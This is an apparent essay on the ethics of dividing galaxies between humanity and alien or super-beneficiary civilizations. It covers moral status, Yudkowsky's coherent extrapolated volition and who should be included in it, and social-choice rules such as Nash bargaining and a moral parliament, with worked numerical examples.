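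In the 2016 chapter, he says that if we meet more advanced aliens, the consequences might be better if humanity deferred to them, or even committed a form of civilizational suicide to give them more space. He expects any aliens we meet to be more advanced, because human civilization is very young by astronomical standards.

An older civilization with better machines may not have better lives. Soares doubts that many advanced alien species are conscious. If humanity made way for an unconscious species, nobody would enjoy the result. Baum also warns that aliens might mislead us. A civilization that wanted a galaxy would have an obvious motive to exaggerate its happiness to universalists.

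### Super-beneficiaries

The philosopher Robert Nozick came up with the best-known objection to maximizing total welfare. He imagined a *utility monster*, which gains more from everything it consumes than the rest of us lose by giving it up. If we ought to maximize total welfare, we ought to sacrifice ourselves to the monster. Baum remarks that because we might meet aliens, this case is more than hypothetical.

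Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom describe a less monstrous version in their 2021 paper *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. They call a being a *super-beneficiary* if it gets far more welfare than a human from the same resources. They are writing about digital minds, which might need very little energy, think much faster than we do and feel more intense pleasures. An alien species could have the same advantages.

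These advantages multiply. Suppose that an alien needs a tenth of the energy that a human needs, experiences ten times as much in each year, and is ten times as happy in each moment of experience. The aliens would then produce a thousand times as much welfare from the same starlight. That would be reason enough to leave them the galaxy even if the recovered share were only 1%, since their use would then need to be only a hundred times as valuable as ours.

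A unit of a super-beneficiary's happiness counts the same as a unit of ours, but super-beneficiaries have more of it. Some philosophers discuss whether a being could instead have higher moral status than a person, so that an equal harm to it would matter more. Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, examines the fear that technology could produce such beings and that ordinary humans would then have less protection from harm. Most people think that scientists may sometimes harm a few mice to save human lives, but not that they may harm a few humans to save other humans. Beings with higher moral status than ours might similarly be entitled to harm a few of us to save their own lives.

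The philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts both that higher moral status is possible and that it would harm anyone else. Douglas thinks Buchanan's response fails and proposes another. *Extraterrestrial intelligence and moral standing* notes that this debate has mostly been about beings who could arise on Earth, and occasionally about Martians.

Whether humanity should yield to beings who would do better depends largely on whether moral status comes in degrees. Savulescu thinks that it does, and Grau quotes him accepting that on this view smarter people have more of a right to live. If status instead has a threshold, everyone above it has the same rights. Williams relies on a similar idea when he discusses Nozick's argument that if we may eat animals because we are smarter, then much smarter visitors may eat us. A meat-eater can reply that what matters is how much an animal understands, not how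 much less it understands than we do. By the same reasoning, a human who understands enough to have a right to life would keep that right however smart the visitors were.

### Rights against displacement

A theory that counts only total welfare treats individuals as replaceable. Some people defend eating meat by saying that a farm animal would never have existed if nobody ate meat, and that another equally happy animal will take its place. *Taking Life* (2011) applies this reasoning to humans by imagining a society that raises clones for their organs and uses the proceeds to raise more clones. Its defenders could say that the clones would never have existed if all the customers had scruples. Singer thinks that anyone who accepts this argument for meat but rejects it for clones is probably just favoring humans.

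The same argument would let happier aliens replace us. One could block it by holding that individuals have a right not to be killed or driven from their homes, even when this would increase total welfare. The right doesn't depend on species, so someone could accept it without accepting Williams's loyalty to humanity. Unlike a moral right, a legal right would need a law that binds both species. Some lawyers have tried to imagine such a law, which they call metalaw.

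The right doesn't depend on species, so it would also restrain us. *Against the Empire* (2008) argues that expanding to seize distant resources that another intelligent species already controls would be aggression. It also doubts that our descendants would be entitled to replace simpler alien life. Desperate need might justify this, but expansion isn't necessary while civilizations can survive some other way.

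So if the library builders already lived in the galaxy, they could claim a right to stay. In the original example, nobody lives there, and only future people would lose anything. *Avoiding Intellectual Stagnation* (2015) asks a question that helps here: when in the Earth's past, if ever, would it have become wrong for aliens to colonize it?

It would clearly be wrong for aliens to colonize Earth today. If they had done so three billion years ago, when Earth had only microbes, humans would never have existed, but it is hard to say whom the colonists would have wronged. If they wouldn't have wronged us by preventing us from existing, we wouldn't wrong the people who might have lived in a distant galaxy by leaving it to someone else. Those people might have had wonderful lives, and a total utilitarian would count their absence as an enormous loss, but it wouldn't violate anyone's rights.

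### A weaker loyalty

Some philosophers accept that humans may favor humans, but only slightly. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, compare this with favoring one's family. Many people think you may save your brother from drowning rather than save two strangers. But you couldn't justify saving one stranger over two on the grounds that the one is of your own race. So it matters whether the relationship behind the preference is valuable in itself.

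Pugh and colleagues modify Williams's burning building thought experiment to find out what we owe to humans as such. They put a permanently unconscious human in one room and a benevolent alien person in another. They think you must save the alien, so being a person seems to matter much more than being human. They then replace the unconscious human with an ordinary one, and find it plausible that it is permissible to save the human.

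Their tentative explanation is that humans share a long biological and cultural history in which they developed the abilities that make them persons. They admit that this explanation needs more defence and might turn out to be speciesism under another name. Even if it succeeds, it provides only weak reasons to favour humans, which apply after we have met our stronger duties to all persons. McMahan thinks species membership could at most justify doing "marginally more" for humans.

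With a recovered share of 64%, the others' use of the galaxy would have to be about 1.56 times as valuable as ours before we should yield the galaxy to them. This figure stays the same if loyalty only breaks ties, but rises to about 1.72 if loyalty makes human lives count for 10% more. Neither version of loyalty would give us reason to refuse to yield to super-beneficiaries.

Pugh and colleagues also discuss the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who defended a bias in favor of keeping valuable things that already exist. We might refuse to demolish the Great Pyramid even to replace it with a more beautiful one. A family might keep a shabby old table because of the conversations they had around it. Cohen thought we have both kinds of reason to preserve human beings, because they are valuable and because we are human ourselves. He also accepted that something much better could outweigh this bias. Critics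 suspect the bias is only a habit of preferring whatever we are used to.

Cohen's argument supports protecting what humans have already made, but it gives little reason to favor a human civilization in a galaxy that no human has visited.

### Surrendering Earth and leaving galaxies alone

The same difference appears when we ask how much morality can demand. Savulescu suggests that self-interest could make it rational for a person to resist being sacrificed, as a soldier might desert even though duty required them to fight. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams was asking whether resistance could be morally justified.

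The philosopher Samuel Scheffler offered a moral justification of this kind in 1982. He proposed that morality permits each of us to give our own interests extra weight. If that weight is *M* and you would lose *L* by making a sacrifice, you may refuse unless others would gain more than *M* × *L*. With a weight of ten, you don't have to give up your life to prevent a loss five times as great.

Giving our own interests ten times the weight of others' would protect us from aliens who would do somewhat better with the Earth than we do, but not from super-beneficiaries who would gain a thousand times what we lost. To resist them, we would need a right that holds no matter how much others would gain. The extra weight also hardly helps us to claim a distant galaxy, because the people alive now would lose almost nothing by leaving it alone, and ten times that loss is still very little.

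So we can, without contradiction, refuse to surrender the Earth and think that we should leave some galaxies to others. Keeping the Earth would also deprive others of very little. Baum notes that it receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's radiation. In principle, aliens could collect nearly all of the rest and leave us our daylight. A strict maximizer would still want the last two-billionth, but anyone who gave even slight weight to our rights or attachments would have no reason to take it.

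Shulman and Bostrom make a similar point about dividing resources. If super-beneficiaries got 99.99% of everything and humans got 0.01%, a total utilitarian would consider this about 99.99% as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Most humans might be nearly as satisfied as if humanity had it all. On the earlier figure of roughly 40 billion reachable galaxies, humans would get about four million. Humans who wanted every galaxy for their own descendants would still object, so the division works best if human values can mostly be satisfied with limited resources.

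Distance also makes coexistence easier. Williams thought that we and the aliens might share moral principles and still be too different to live together. The best we could do might be to agree to live far apart and not attack each other, which would leave our peculiarities, or prejudices, unchanged. The benevolent managers are troubling mainly because they want to live among us and reform us. Library builders a billion light years away could be much wiser than us without interfering with anyone on Earth.

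We could also change our minds more easily about giving up a galaxy than about giving up the Earth. If humanity destroyed itself for the sake of aliens it thought were happier, and they turned out to feel nothing, nobody could undo the mistake. But we could wait another century before setting out for a distant galaxy and lose almost nothing. Baum recommends similar caution about sending powerful messages to aliens, since there is no urgent reason to send them and we couldn't call them back.

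But if we leave a galaxy alone, whoever arrives next will take it, and this might be Carlsmith's locusts instead of the library builders we admire. Someone who wanted the library builders to have the galaxy might have to claim it first and hold it for them.

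## Whose wishes to start from when values are extrapolated

Anyone who held a galaxy on behalf of others would have to find out what those others wanted. Asking them might not work well, because people often want things only because they are misinformed. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed acting on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. He meant this as a goal for a machine far more intelligent than any human, but a civilization could use the same procedure to decide what to do with a galaxy.

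### How the procedure works

Yudkowsky imagines that Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. If we know this and hand him box A, we have done what he said without helping him. If Fred knew where the diamond was, he would choose box B. That choice is a simple case of *extrapolated volition*, which is what a person or group would want if they knew more, thought better and had reflected for longer.

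The procedure begins by choosing a group of people whose wishes will be extrapolated. A machine then models each member's mind. It leaves the people unchanged but alters their models by adding knowledge, simulating a year of thought, or working out what each person would believe after fifty more years of growing up. The models also influence one another, since nobody forms their values alone.

People can also have desires they wish they didn't have. Suppose Fred tells himself he wants to kill Steve because Steve is dangerous, but his real motive is hatred. If Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified by his plan once the hatred faded, then killing Steve is not part of his volition.

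Next, the machine compares the results, considering how strong and settled each wish is as well as how many people share it. A strong, settled wish of 10% of people can outweigh a weak, confused wish of 60%. A wish also counts for less if the machine can't predict it reliably (Yudkowsky calls this *spread*) or if the person would find it hard to understand today (*distance*).

Finally, the machine acts where the extrapolated wishes agree and holds back where they don't. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later online account of the proposal, gives the example of people who all want to stay alive but disagree about pizza toppings. The machine should protect their lives and let them choose their own pizza. In a remark quoted in *coherent extrapolated volition*, Yudkowsky explains that "coherent" means the machine should act only on the parts of people's wishes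 that agree, not that their wishes will turn out to agree.

It takes less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. He also worries that demanding too much agreement would make it hard to improve the procedure.

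Yudkowsky meant the procedure only as a starting point. People's extrapolated wishes could replace it with a different procedure, or with none. He also accepted that humanity might not want anything coherent, in which case the machine should shut down rather than force an answer.

### The case for living humans only

Yudkowsky would start with everyone alive today and nobody else. Arbital argues that this is a simple place to stop, which people could agree on without long negotiation. The group includes small children and isolated tribes who have never heard of AI, because ignoring living people who are powerless would be unfair. It leaves out the dead, such as the physicist Leo Szilard, but the living could decide to include them.

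Starting with every living human should also give people less reason to fight. If the builders extrapolated only their own wishes, everyone else would have a motive to stop them. Yudkowsky imagines terrorists who are about to build such a machine but are afraid of making a mistake. We couldn't persuade them to program it with our values, but we might persuade them to look beyond their present opinions and include everyone, because they would want us to do the same. Arbital compares this to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron but can agree to settle it by experiment.

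Arbital adds that people who care about others will extend the benefits to them. If most of us would decide after reflection that animals matter, our extrapolated wishes will protect them. Even a small minority could be enough if it cares a great deal and the majority gains little from hurting animals. If giving animals a say from the start was a mistake, it might be impossible to undo. Animals that could reflect might have very strange wishes, such as outvoting humans and ruling over other animals that suffer.

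One commenter on the Arbital page doubts that living humans are such an obvious group to choose. One could also count all humans who have ever lived, everyone who would have been born, or every creature whose wishes we could extrapolate. A rich person might want votes to follow present influence. Equal votes would take power away from almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved, who are the people best placed to start a conflict. Giving the powerful more votes might avoid conflict better, but few people would call that fair.

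The argument that caring people will look after everyone else also depends on how many people care. Yudkowsky asks what would happen if only 20% of people were kind. The other 80% might allow anyone with a computer to create conscious beings and torture them, since the 80% would lose nothing by it. He considers this a real possibility, but thinks that building in a rule against it would amount to the programmers taking over the world.

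As a partial remedy, Arbital suggests checking the result for humanity as a whole against the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors. If the result failed this check, the machine would run the procedure again, excluding any wishes that would lead someone with unchecked power to ignore everyone else. This might protect the tortured minds, but it gives a small group a veto over what everyone else wants.

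### Moret's case for all sentient beings

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* (2023), Moret argues that those whose wishes are left out shouldn't have to depend on other people's kindness for protection. Suppose a laboratory extrapolated only men's wishes. After enough reflection, men might care about women's interests as much as their own, but women would have good reason not to rely on this. Moret thinks animals and digital minds are in the same position if we extrapolate only human wishes. Their position is probably worse, because people tend to care less about creatures unlike themselves and already cause immense suffering on factory farms for the sake of taste.

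*animal welfare concerns are dominated by post asi futures* raises a similar doubt about whether human wishes would ever converge on ending the suffering of wild animals. Some people might sincerely want to keep parts of nature as they are, or to live a pastoral life among unmodified animals until the end of the universe.

Moret proposes *sentientist coherent extrapolated volition*, which would start with all sentient beings (those that can have good or bad experiences) that our actions could affect. Moret argues that we should include any creature with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, because risking harm to it is worse than not risking harm. Moret rejects simplicity as a reason to start with only living humans, since extrapolating a single person would be simpler still.

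Having moral status doesn't by itself entitle a creature to a vote on what everyone else should do. We can care about a baby's pain without letting the baby make decisions for other people. If we include a creature that turns out to feel nothing, its extrapolated wishes will also take influence away from creatures that do feel. Moret's best argument is that a vote keeps its holder safe even when nobody else cares about them.

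Future beings would get a say once they existed. Moret rejects the alternative of counting, before each action, all the beings that would probably exist after it, because the machine could then create enormous numbers of minds with very simple wishes, satisfy them, and ignore everyone else. Under Moret's rule, the beings who already have a say decide which new minds to create, knowing that the newcomers will get a say too.

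Some of the minds Moret would include might have terrible values. Predators want to hunt, and we don't know what they would want after reflection. Moret answers that their prey's wishes would count too. The wish to escape extreme suffering is probably the strongest any sentient being can have, so if predators' wishes led to suffering on a vast scale, the wishes of all their victims would count heavily against that outcome.

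This answer works well when there are victims who object. It is less reassuring about the civilization that puts its young through terrible ordeals, because the young might come to believe the ordeals ennobled them. It also can't help when the loss is that people never exist. If the library builders kept a galaxy almost empty, the people who might have lived there would have no wishes to count.

Moret isn't sure that anyone should try this in practice. People who would accept a machine that extrapolates only human wishes might fight one that includes animals, and the animals could end up worse off. A machine that valued digital minds might also create huge numbers of them without detecting that they were suffering.

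### Including civilizations nobody has seen

Arbital also considers including every intelligent being in the universe, and gives similar reasons against it. Many of them might have wishes as alien as those of a parasitic wasp, and they aren't here to object if we leave them out. Our extrapolated wishes could still include them later if that was a good idea.

On Hanson's model, though, Earth's descendants could eventually meet an alien civilization, which might complain if they held galaxies it wanted. Avoiding conflict would then be a reason to take its wishes seriously, but our descendants could negotiate when they met it, so we wouldn't need to guess its wishes now.

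Moret's rule seems to require more than this. If Earth's descendants take a galaxy that the library builders would have used, they affect the builders. So if the builders exist and are sentient, they should have a say from the beginning. A civilization too distant for us ever to affect would not get a say, even if it had strong preferences about what we do.

A machine could study human brains and the behavior of animals, but it couldn't observe a civilization that nobody has detected. To include unknown aliens, it would need a probability distribution over the minds they might have.

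This distribution would have to cover how likely each kind of civilization is, where it might be, what its members value, whether they can feel anything, and whether machines have replaced them. Soares guesses that many advanced species are not conscious. If that is right, counting only sentient beings would exclude a large part of the distribution.

The machine would then have to work out how reflection would change each species. Yudkowsky's procedure relies partly on people wanting to be better than they are. Another species might not want this, or might want to become less merciful, and we couldn't tell which from our knowledge of physics.

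Extrapolating from both human and alien wishes would require deciding how much each species should count. If there is a 1% chance that a civilization with a trillion members exists, the expected number of those aliens is ten billion, so counting every individual equally would give them more weight than the roughly eight billion humans. And if the trillion members share one mind, they might deserve a trillion votes or only one.

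A simplified example shows how much these guesses matter. Suppose every human, after reflection, would want to fill a galaxy with happy lives. Some of the possible aliens would agree, and the others would want to fill it with libraries. If *w* is the aliens' total weight compared with humanity's, and *q* is the share of the aliens' weight that favors happy lives, the share of the combined weight that favors happy lives is (1 + *wq*)/(1 + *w*).

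| Share of alien weight favoring happy lives | Aliens have a tenth of humanity's weight | Aliens have equal weight | Aliens have nine times the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 95% | 91% |
| 50% | 95% | 75% | 55% |
| 10% | 92% | 55% | 19% |

If the machine needs 90% agreement before it acts, it will fill the galaxy with happy lives in every case where the aliens have little weight, but only in the top row if they have equal weight. If they have nine times our weight and mostly disagree with us, a large majority will favor libraries. We could hardly learn from evidence which case we are in.

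Other questions depend much less on the distribution. Almost any creature that can suffer would object to being tortured, so *q* would be close to 100% and the answer would barely change with *w*. Yudkowsky's rules would also give unpredictable wishes less power to make things happen than to prevent them. Including unknown aliens would therefore mostly strengthen prohibitions that nearly every sentient species would accept, and would provide much less guidance about what to build.

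Humans would also have to write the first version of the distribution, so the aliens' votes would depend on human assumptions. We could instead ask our extrapolated selves to estimate what aliens want, since they would know more than we do. But we would then be starting from humans after all, and the aliens would again depend on how much those humans cared about them.

A more modest policy would be to extrapolate only the wishes of beings we have evidence of, and add others as we discover them. This leaves out undetected aliens, which Moret might consider unfair, but it avoids inventing wishes for them. It would be safest to also postpone irreversible decisions about distant galaxies, though a century probably wouldn't be long enough to find anyone.

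### Decisions that come before any vote

These difficulties also arise among humans. Baum (2020) argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that society has no single overall view for a machine to discover. The machine's designers must first make three kinds of ethical decision: whose views count (*standing*), how to find out what those views are (*measurement*), and how to combine them (*aggregation*).

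Someone has to make these decisions before the procedure can run. For example, before consulting a hive species, we would have to decide whether to include it, whether to rely on what it says or on what it would want after reflection, and how many votes to give it.

Yudkowsky might reply that the starting group can correct these decisions later. He would start with humans and admit chimpanzees if humans' extrapolated wishes favored it. But the result could depend on who is in the starting group. A group of humans might always refuse to admit chimpanzees, while a group that already included chimpanzees might never agree to expel them. Each group would approve of its own membership, but that approval wouldn't show that the membership was right.

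Yudkowsky accepts that different reasonable starting points could lead to different stable results, and he doesn't mind as long as each result is a good place to live. That attitude is sensible when choosing between two good futures, but it is less comforting to anyone left out of one of them.

People could also manipulate the result by changing who gets counted. Baum, in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, mentions fertility policy and genocide as ways to do this. When several civilizations are involved, counting every individual equally would reward whoever reproduced fastest, including Carlsmith's locusts, while counting every civilization equally would reward those that split into many small ones.

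Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that combining people's views still relies on deep moral commitments, but moves them elsewhere, often where they are harder to see. For example, someone who says "let everyone decide" has already taken a moral position on who counts as "everyone".

### Would humans agree with each other?

Starting from the wishes of humans alone would make more sense if humans, after reflection, would agree with each other much more than with aliens. Carlsmith questioned in 2024 whether they would. People usually expect aliens to want something different after reflection because aliens start with different values and might revise them differently. But humans also differ in their genes, upbringing and experience, so reflection might lead them to different values too.

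If value is fragile, even small differences between humans could matter a great deal. Two people might agree about nearly everything in ordinary life, where neither can get exactly what they want. But if each could redesign a whole galaxy, one might fill it with intense pleasure and the other with quiet friendship. Each might then think the other's galaxy was mostly wasted, which is the same worry people have about aliens.

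Yudkowsky gives some reasons to expect more agreement. Many disputes are about facts, so they should shrink as people learn more. Others come from impulses that people would rather not have. He also thinks that kind wishes reinforce each other in a way that hateful ones don't. Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, while Gandhi and Martin Luther King both wished everyone well.

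But people who love everyone can still disagree about what would be good for them. Arbital concedes that humans probably don't all have the same underlying moral questions in mind, so their extrapolated wishes may conflict. The commenter on its page thinks there would be enough resources to give everyone a happy, normal life, but that people would still have competing preferences about the wider world. One person may want a galaxy to contain as many people as possible, while another wants it to remain wild.

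If Carlsmith's worry is justified, the distinction between human and alien values matters less. A mathematician might decide after long reflection that great proofs are worth more than large numbers of happy lives, and would have more in common with the library builders than with most humans. The average human's values would probably still be closer to ours than the average alien's, but shared values would no longer be a reason to include every human and exclude every alien. The remaining reasons to start with humans would be practical. For example, we can study them and we need their cooperation.

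The machine would also do less if humans disagreed. It might prevent extinction and torture, since nearly everyone would want it to, but leave distant galaxies alone because people wanted different things done with them. Those galaxies would then go to whoever arrived next, unless the machine claimed them and kept them unused until humans decided.

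## Ways of giving several value sources a say

If humans agreed to count the library builders' wishes as well as their own, they would still need a rule for combining the two into one division of the galaxies. Economists and political theorists have long studied such rules for groups of people who disagree. More recently, philosophers have applied them to *moral uncertainty*, where one person has to act without knowing which moral theory is right. The same rules work for civilizations if each civilization takes the place of a person or a theory.

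### Dividing 100 galaxies

Suppose two value sources, H and A, have to divide 100 galaxies. If H gets *h* galaxies, its utility is √*h*/10 and A's is (100 − *h*)/100. Each source therefore has a utility of 0 if it gets nothing and 1 if it gets everything. H might be Earth's descendants, if they care less about each extra galaxy the more they have. A might be the library builders, if the hundredth galaxy of libraries matters as much to them as the first. Both sources start with equal weight.

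Under *winner takes all*, the source with the most weight gets every galaxy. Equal weights produce a tie, but a source with 51% of the weight would get all 100 galaxies, leaving none for a source with 49%. The result also depends on how we divide the sources. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes someone who is 90% sure of utilitarianism, split equally among ten versions of it, and gives the other 10% to egoism. Each version gets 9%, so egoism wins. Similarly, if Earth's descendants had 60% of the weight but split into two equal factions, the library builders could take everything with 40%.

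A *lottery* gives each source a chance of winning equal to its weight. With equal weights, H and A toss a coin for all 100 galaxies, and each has an expected utility of 0.5. Even a small minority has some chance, but the loser gets nothing. Both sources could also do better by making a deal before the toss. If H took 36 galaxies and A took 64, H would have a utility of 0.6 and A would have 0.64. Any split that gives H more than 25 galaxies and fewer than 50 would be better for both than the toss.

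### Adding utilities

We could instead choose the split with the highest total utility. An extra galaxy raises H's utility by about 1/(20√*h*) and lowers A's by 1/100. These amounts are equal when √*h* is 5, so H gets 25 galaxies. H's utility is then 0.5, the same as its expected utility from the coin toss. A's is 0.75, so A gets the whole benefit of avoiding the toss.

If the sources have unequal weights, we multiply each one's utility by its weight before adding. Philosophers who apply this rule to moral theories call it *maximizing expected choiceworthiness*.

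The rule needs a common scale. Otherwise a civilization could get every galaxy by claiming that one library was worth a trillion human lives. Newberry and Ord give the example of a theory on which killing any insect is as bad as killing a person. Someone who thought this theory very unlikely might still have to let it decide how they live, because so much would be at stake if it were true.

One solution is to *normalize* the utilities, which means stretching or shrinking each source's scale until the scales match in some way. H's and A's scales already have the same range, 0 to 1. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, also discuss matching the standard deviation, which measures how widely the utilities spread around their average. If we count every possible split equally, matching the standard deviation gives H 37.5 galaxies instead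 of 25.

Options that nobody would choose can also change the result. Suppose there is a third way to use all the galaxies, which is worthless to A and as bad for H as owning every galaxy would be good. H's utilities now run from −1 to 1. Matching the ranges halves the value of each galaxy to H, and its share falls from 25 galaxies to about 6. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that we can avoid this by normalizing only over the *Pareto frontier*, the set of options for which no alternative is better for one source without being worse for another. The third use isn't on the frontier, so it would no longer affect H's share.

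### Nash bargaining

The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule that compares each possible deal with a *fallback*, which is what happens if the sources fail to agree. Let *d*(H) and *d*(A) be their utilities at the fallback, *u*(H) and *u*(A) their utilities under a deal, and *w* H's share of the weight. The rule chooses the deal that maximizes

(*u*(H) − *d*(H))^*w* × (*u*(A) − *d*(A))^(1 − *w*)

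With equal weights and a fallback of zero for both, this means maximizing √*h* × (100 − *h*). At the best split, giving H one more galaxy would raise H's utility by the same percentage as it lowered A's. That happens when 1/(2*h*) equals 1/(100 − *h*), so H gets about 33 galaxies. H's utility is then 0.58 and A's is 0.67, so both do better than in the lottery.

Nash's rule doesn't need a common scale. Doubling all of H's utilities would multiply every product by the same factor, so the same split would still be best. Splitting H into identical factions makes no difference, because the factions' exponents add up to the original one.

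However, the result depends heavily on the fallback. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that moral theories bargain only metaphorically, so there may be no fact about what would happen if their talks failed. The fallback could be the worst outcome for each theory, a lottery between the theories, or doing nothing. In our example, making the coin toss the fallback raises H's share to about 37 galaxies.

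Civilizations that can reach each other may have a real fallback if talks fail, such as war. If a war would destroy half the galaxies and leave A with the rest, Nash bargaining would give H only about 17. The source with less to fear from failed talks gets a better deal. This makes agreement more likely, but it is hardly a reason to call the deal fair.

The outcome also depends on whether the sources bargain over all decisions together or each one separately. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who gives equal weight to two moral theories and faces two decisions. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give a million dollars to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. A utilitarian theory slightly favors killing the one and strongly favors reducing extinction risk. A common-sense theory slightly favors helping the homeless and strongly opposes killing.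 If the theories bargain over each decision separately, Jenny tosses a coin for each under Nash's rule. If they bargain over both together, she lets the two die and gives the money to reduce extinction risk, which satisfies each theory's strong preference and overrides only its slight one.

Civilizations that bargained over one galaxy at a time could miss similar deals. But a single bargain over everything in reach would be extremely complicated. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider it a problem that Nash bargaining gives such different advice in the two cases, and they tentatively conclude that it is worse than at least one version of adding utilities.

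### The moral parliament

A *moral parliament* is a procedure in which delegates for different moral views bargain and vote. Bostrom (2009) described an early, informal version, calling it "a kind of metaphor" that left some details open. Newberry and Ord make it more precise. Each view gets delegates in proportion to its weight. The delegates negotiate and may propose new options or trade votes on one question for votes on another. Each delegate then votes for one option, expecting the winner to be chosen by a lottery in which each option's chance equals its share of the votes.

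The lottery makes it worth bargaining with small groups, since every vote affects the odds. But it could select an option that almost everyone hates. Newberry and Ord therefore suggest that the delegates should believe there will be a lottery, while the option with the most votes actually wins.

Newberry and Ord illustrate the parliamentary approach with Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives 40% of her confidence to the view that only human welfare matters, which favours the pie because she would enjoy it most. She gives 30% to a view that also counts the welfare of pigs but not clams, 10% to one that counts all animals, and 20% to an absolute ban on eating pork. Under winner takes all, she would follow the view she has most confidence in and have the pie. In a parliament of 100 delegates, divided in proportion to her confidence, 60 would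 strongly oppose the pie and ten the clams, but none would strongly oppose the curry. Newberry and Ord think the delegates would probably settle on the curry, even though it is the first choice of few.

In the galaxy example, H and A would have 50 delegates each. A deal that gave H between 25 and 50 galaxies would be better for both sides than the expected lottery, but the procedure doesn't determine which deal they would reach. If they bargained by Nash's rule with the lottery as the fallback, H would again get about 37 galaxies.

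Newberry and Ord also claim that a parliament can find compromises that adding utilities would miss, but this is doubtful for some of the compromises they have in mind. Suppose the only alternative to giving one side everything is an option worth 0.45 to each. Adding utilities rules it out, because its total is 0.9 and giving one side everything totals 1. But delegates who expected a fair lottery between the two sides would also reject it, since the lottery is worth 0.5 to each. They would accept it only if they especially wanted to avoid the worst outcome.

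Three or more sources can also produce inconsistent decisions. Suppose three civilizations with equal weight disagree about whether a galaxy should contain cities, libraries or wilderness:

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth's descendants | Cities | Libraries | Wilderness |
| Library builders | Libraries | Wilderness | Cities |
| A third civilization | Wilderness | Cities | Libraries |

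Two of the three prefer cities to libraries, two prefer libraries to wilderness, and two prefer wilderness to cities. Whichever they choose, a majority would prefer one of the other options. Newberry and Ord think almost any method that stops high-stakes theories from dominating will have similar problems. Considering every decision together would remove the inconsistency, but they doubt anyone could work out the answer.

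Newberry and Ord can stipulate that imaginary delegates believe in a lottery that will never take place. Delegates from real civilizations would find out that there was no lottery, and the larger side would then have less reason to compromise.

Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, discusses a version that avoids this trick. Each view gets resources in proportion to its weight, and the views then bargain over what to do with them. H and A would start with 50 galaxies each, giving H a utility of 0.71 and A a utility of 0.5. If the galaxies were all alike and H and A had nothing else to trade, they would keep this split, because any transfer would make one of them worse off.

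### Why satiable values make sharing cheap

H's first galaxy gives it 10% of its maximum utility, while A loses only 1% of its own maximum by giving that galaxy up. H's last galaxy would add only about 0.5%, half of what the same galaxy would be worth to A. Sharing works well because H's gain from each extra galaxy falls quickly.

Bostrom thinks human values are like this. Most of us would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of 100. H has the same preference, because the certain galaxy gives it a utility of 0.1 and the gamble gives it an expected utility of 0.01. A is indifferent, because both options are worth 0.01 to it.

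H still needs 81 galaxies to reach a utility of 0.9, so its values are only mildly satiable. If one galaxy could meet 99% of H's wishes, A could have the other 99 and both would be 99% satisfied, which is far better than they could both expect from any coin toss.

If both sources valued galaxies as A does, every split would have the same total utility. An even split and a coin toss would each give both sources an expected utility of 0.5, so they would gain nothing by bargaining. Adding utilities would also become very sensitive to the weights, since a source with 51% of the weight would get every galaxy. Nash bargaining from a fallback of zero would give that source 51 galaxies.

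Human values may also be less satiable than Bostrom suggests. A person who wants comfort and good company can be content with much less than a galaxy, but a total utilitarian wants every galaxy full of happy people. If total utilitarians represented humanity, H's utility would be much more like A's.

### How much each civilization should count

So far H and A have had equal weight. Bostrom lists several other ways to assign votes. Each person, each country or each civilization could have one vote. Votes could also depend on energy or computing power. Or civilizations could get more votes if they are older, if they are more powerful, or if they have certain kinds of preferences.

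Suppose there are nine billion of Earth's descendants and one billion library builders, but the library builders use nine times as much energy. H then has 90% of the weight if we count people, 50% if we count civilizations and 10% if we count energy. This is how many galaxies it would get:

| Rule | By energy (10%) | By civilization (50%) | By person (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 0 | Tie | 100 |
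| Lottery | 10% chance of 100 | 50% chance of 100 | 90% chance of 100 |
| Adding utilities | 0.3 | 25 | 100 |
| Nash bargaining, zero fallback | 5 | 33 | 82 |
| Moral parliament | 1 to 10 | 25 to 50 | 81 to 90 |

Under Nash bargaining, H's share ranges from 5 to 82 galaxies depending on the weights, but with equal weights, Nash bargaining and adding utilities differ by only about eight galaxies. Adding utilities also disadvantages minorities. It gives A nothing when A has 10% of the weight, whereas a lottery would give A a 10% chance of getting everything.

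A moral parliament usually weights moral theories by how likely we think each is to be true. A moral realist could weight civilizations the same way, by how likely each is to be right about value. An anti-realist needs another basis, such as what each civilization is entitled to or what would keep the peace.

Weighting each civilization's say by population seems fair if each person matters equally, although it rewards fast reproduction. Weighting by energy rewards whoever has already taken the most, such as Carlsmith's locusts. Weighting by seniority protects civilizations that settled first and made plans, but nobody chooses when their species evolves. Weighting by power gives the strong less reason to fight, because they already get roughly what a war would win them, but the weak would have no reason to think the result is just.

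Giving votes to certain kinds of preferences could favor peaceful or easily satisfied civilizations. But whoever chose those preferences would already have decided much of what the vote was supposed to settle. Bostrom warns against picking the scheme we find fairest and insisting on it regardless of what other civilizations think.

### Diversity as a reason for shares

Someone might want several civilizations to have galaxies, even if none had a right to any, because they think a varied universe is better than a uniform one. Andrea Owe and Seth Baum concluded in 2024 that diversity has some claim to being valuable for its own sake, but that it often conflicts with other values, which often outweigh it.

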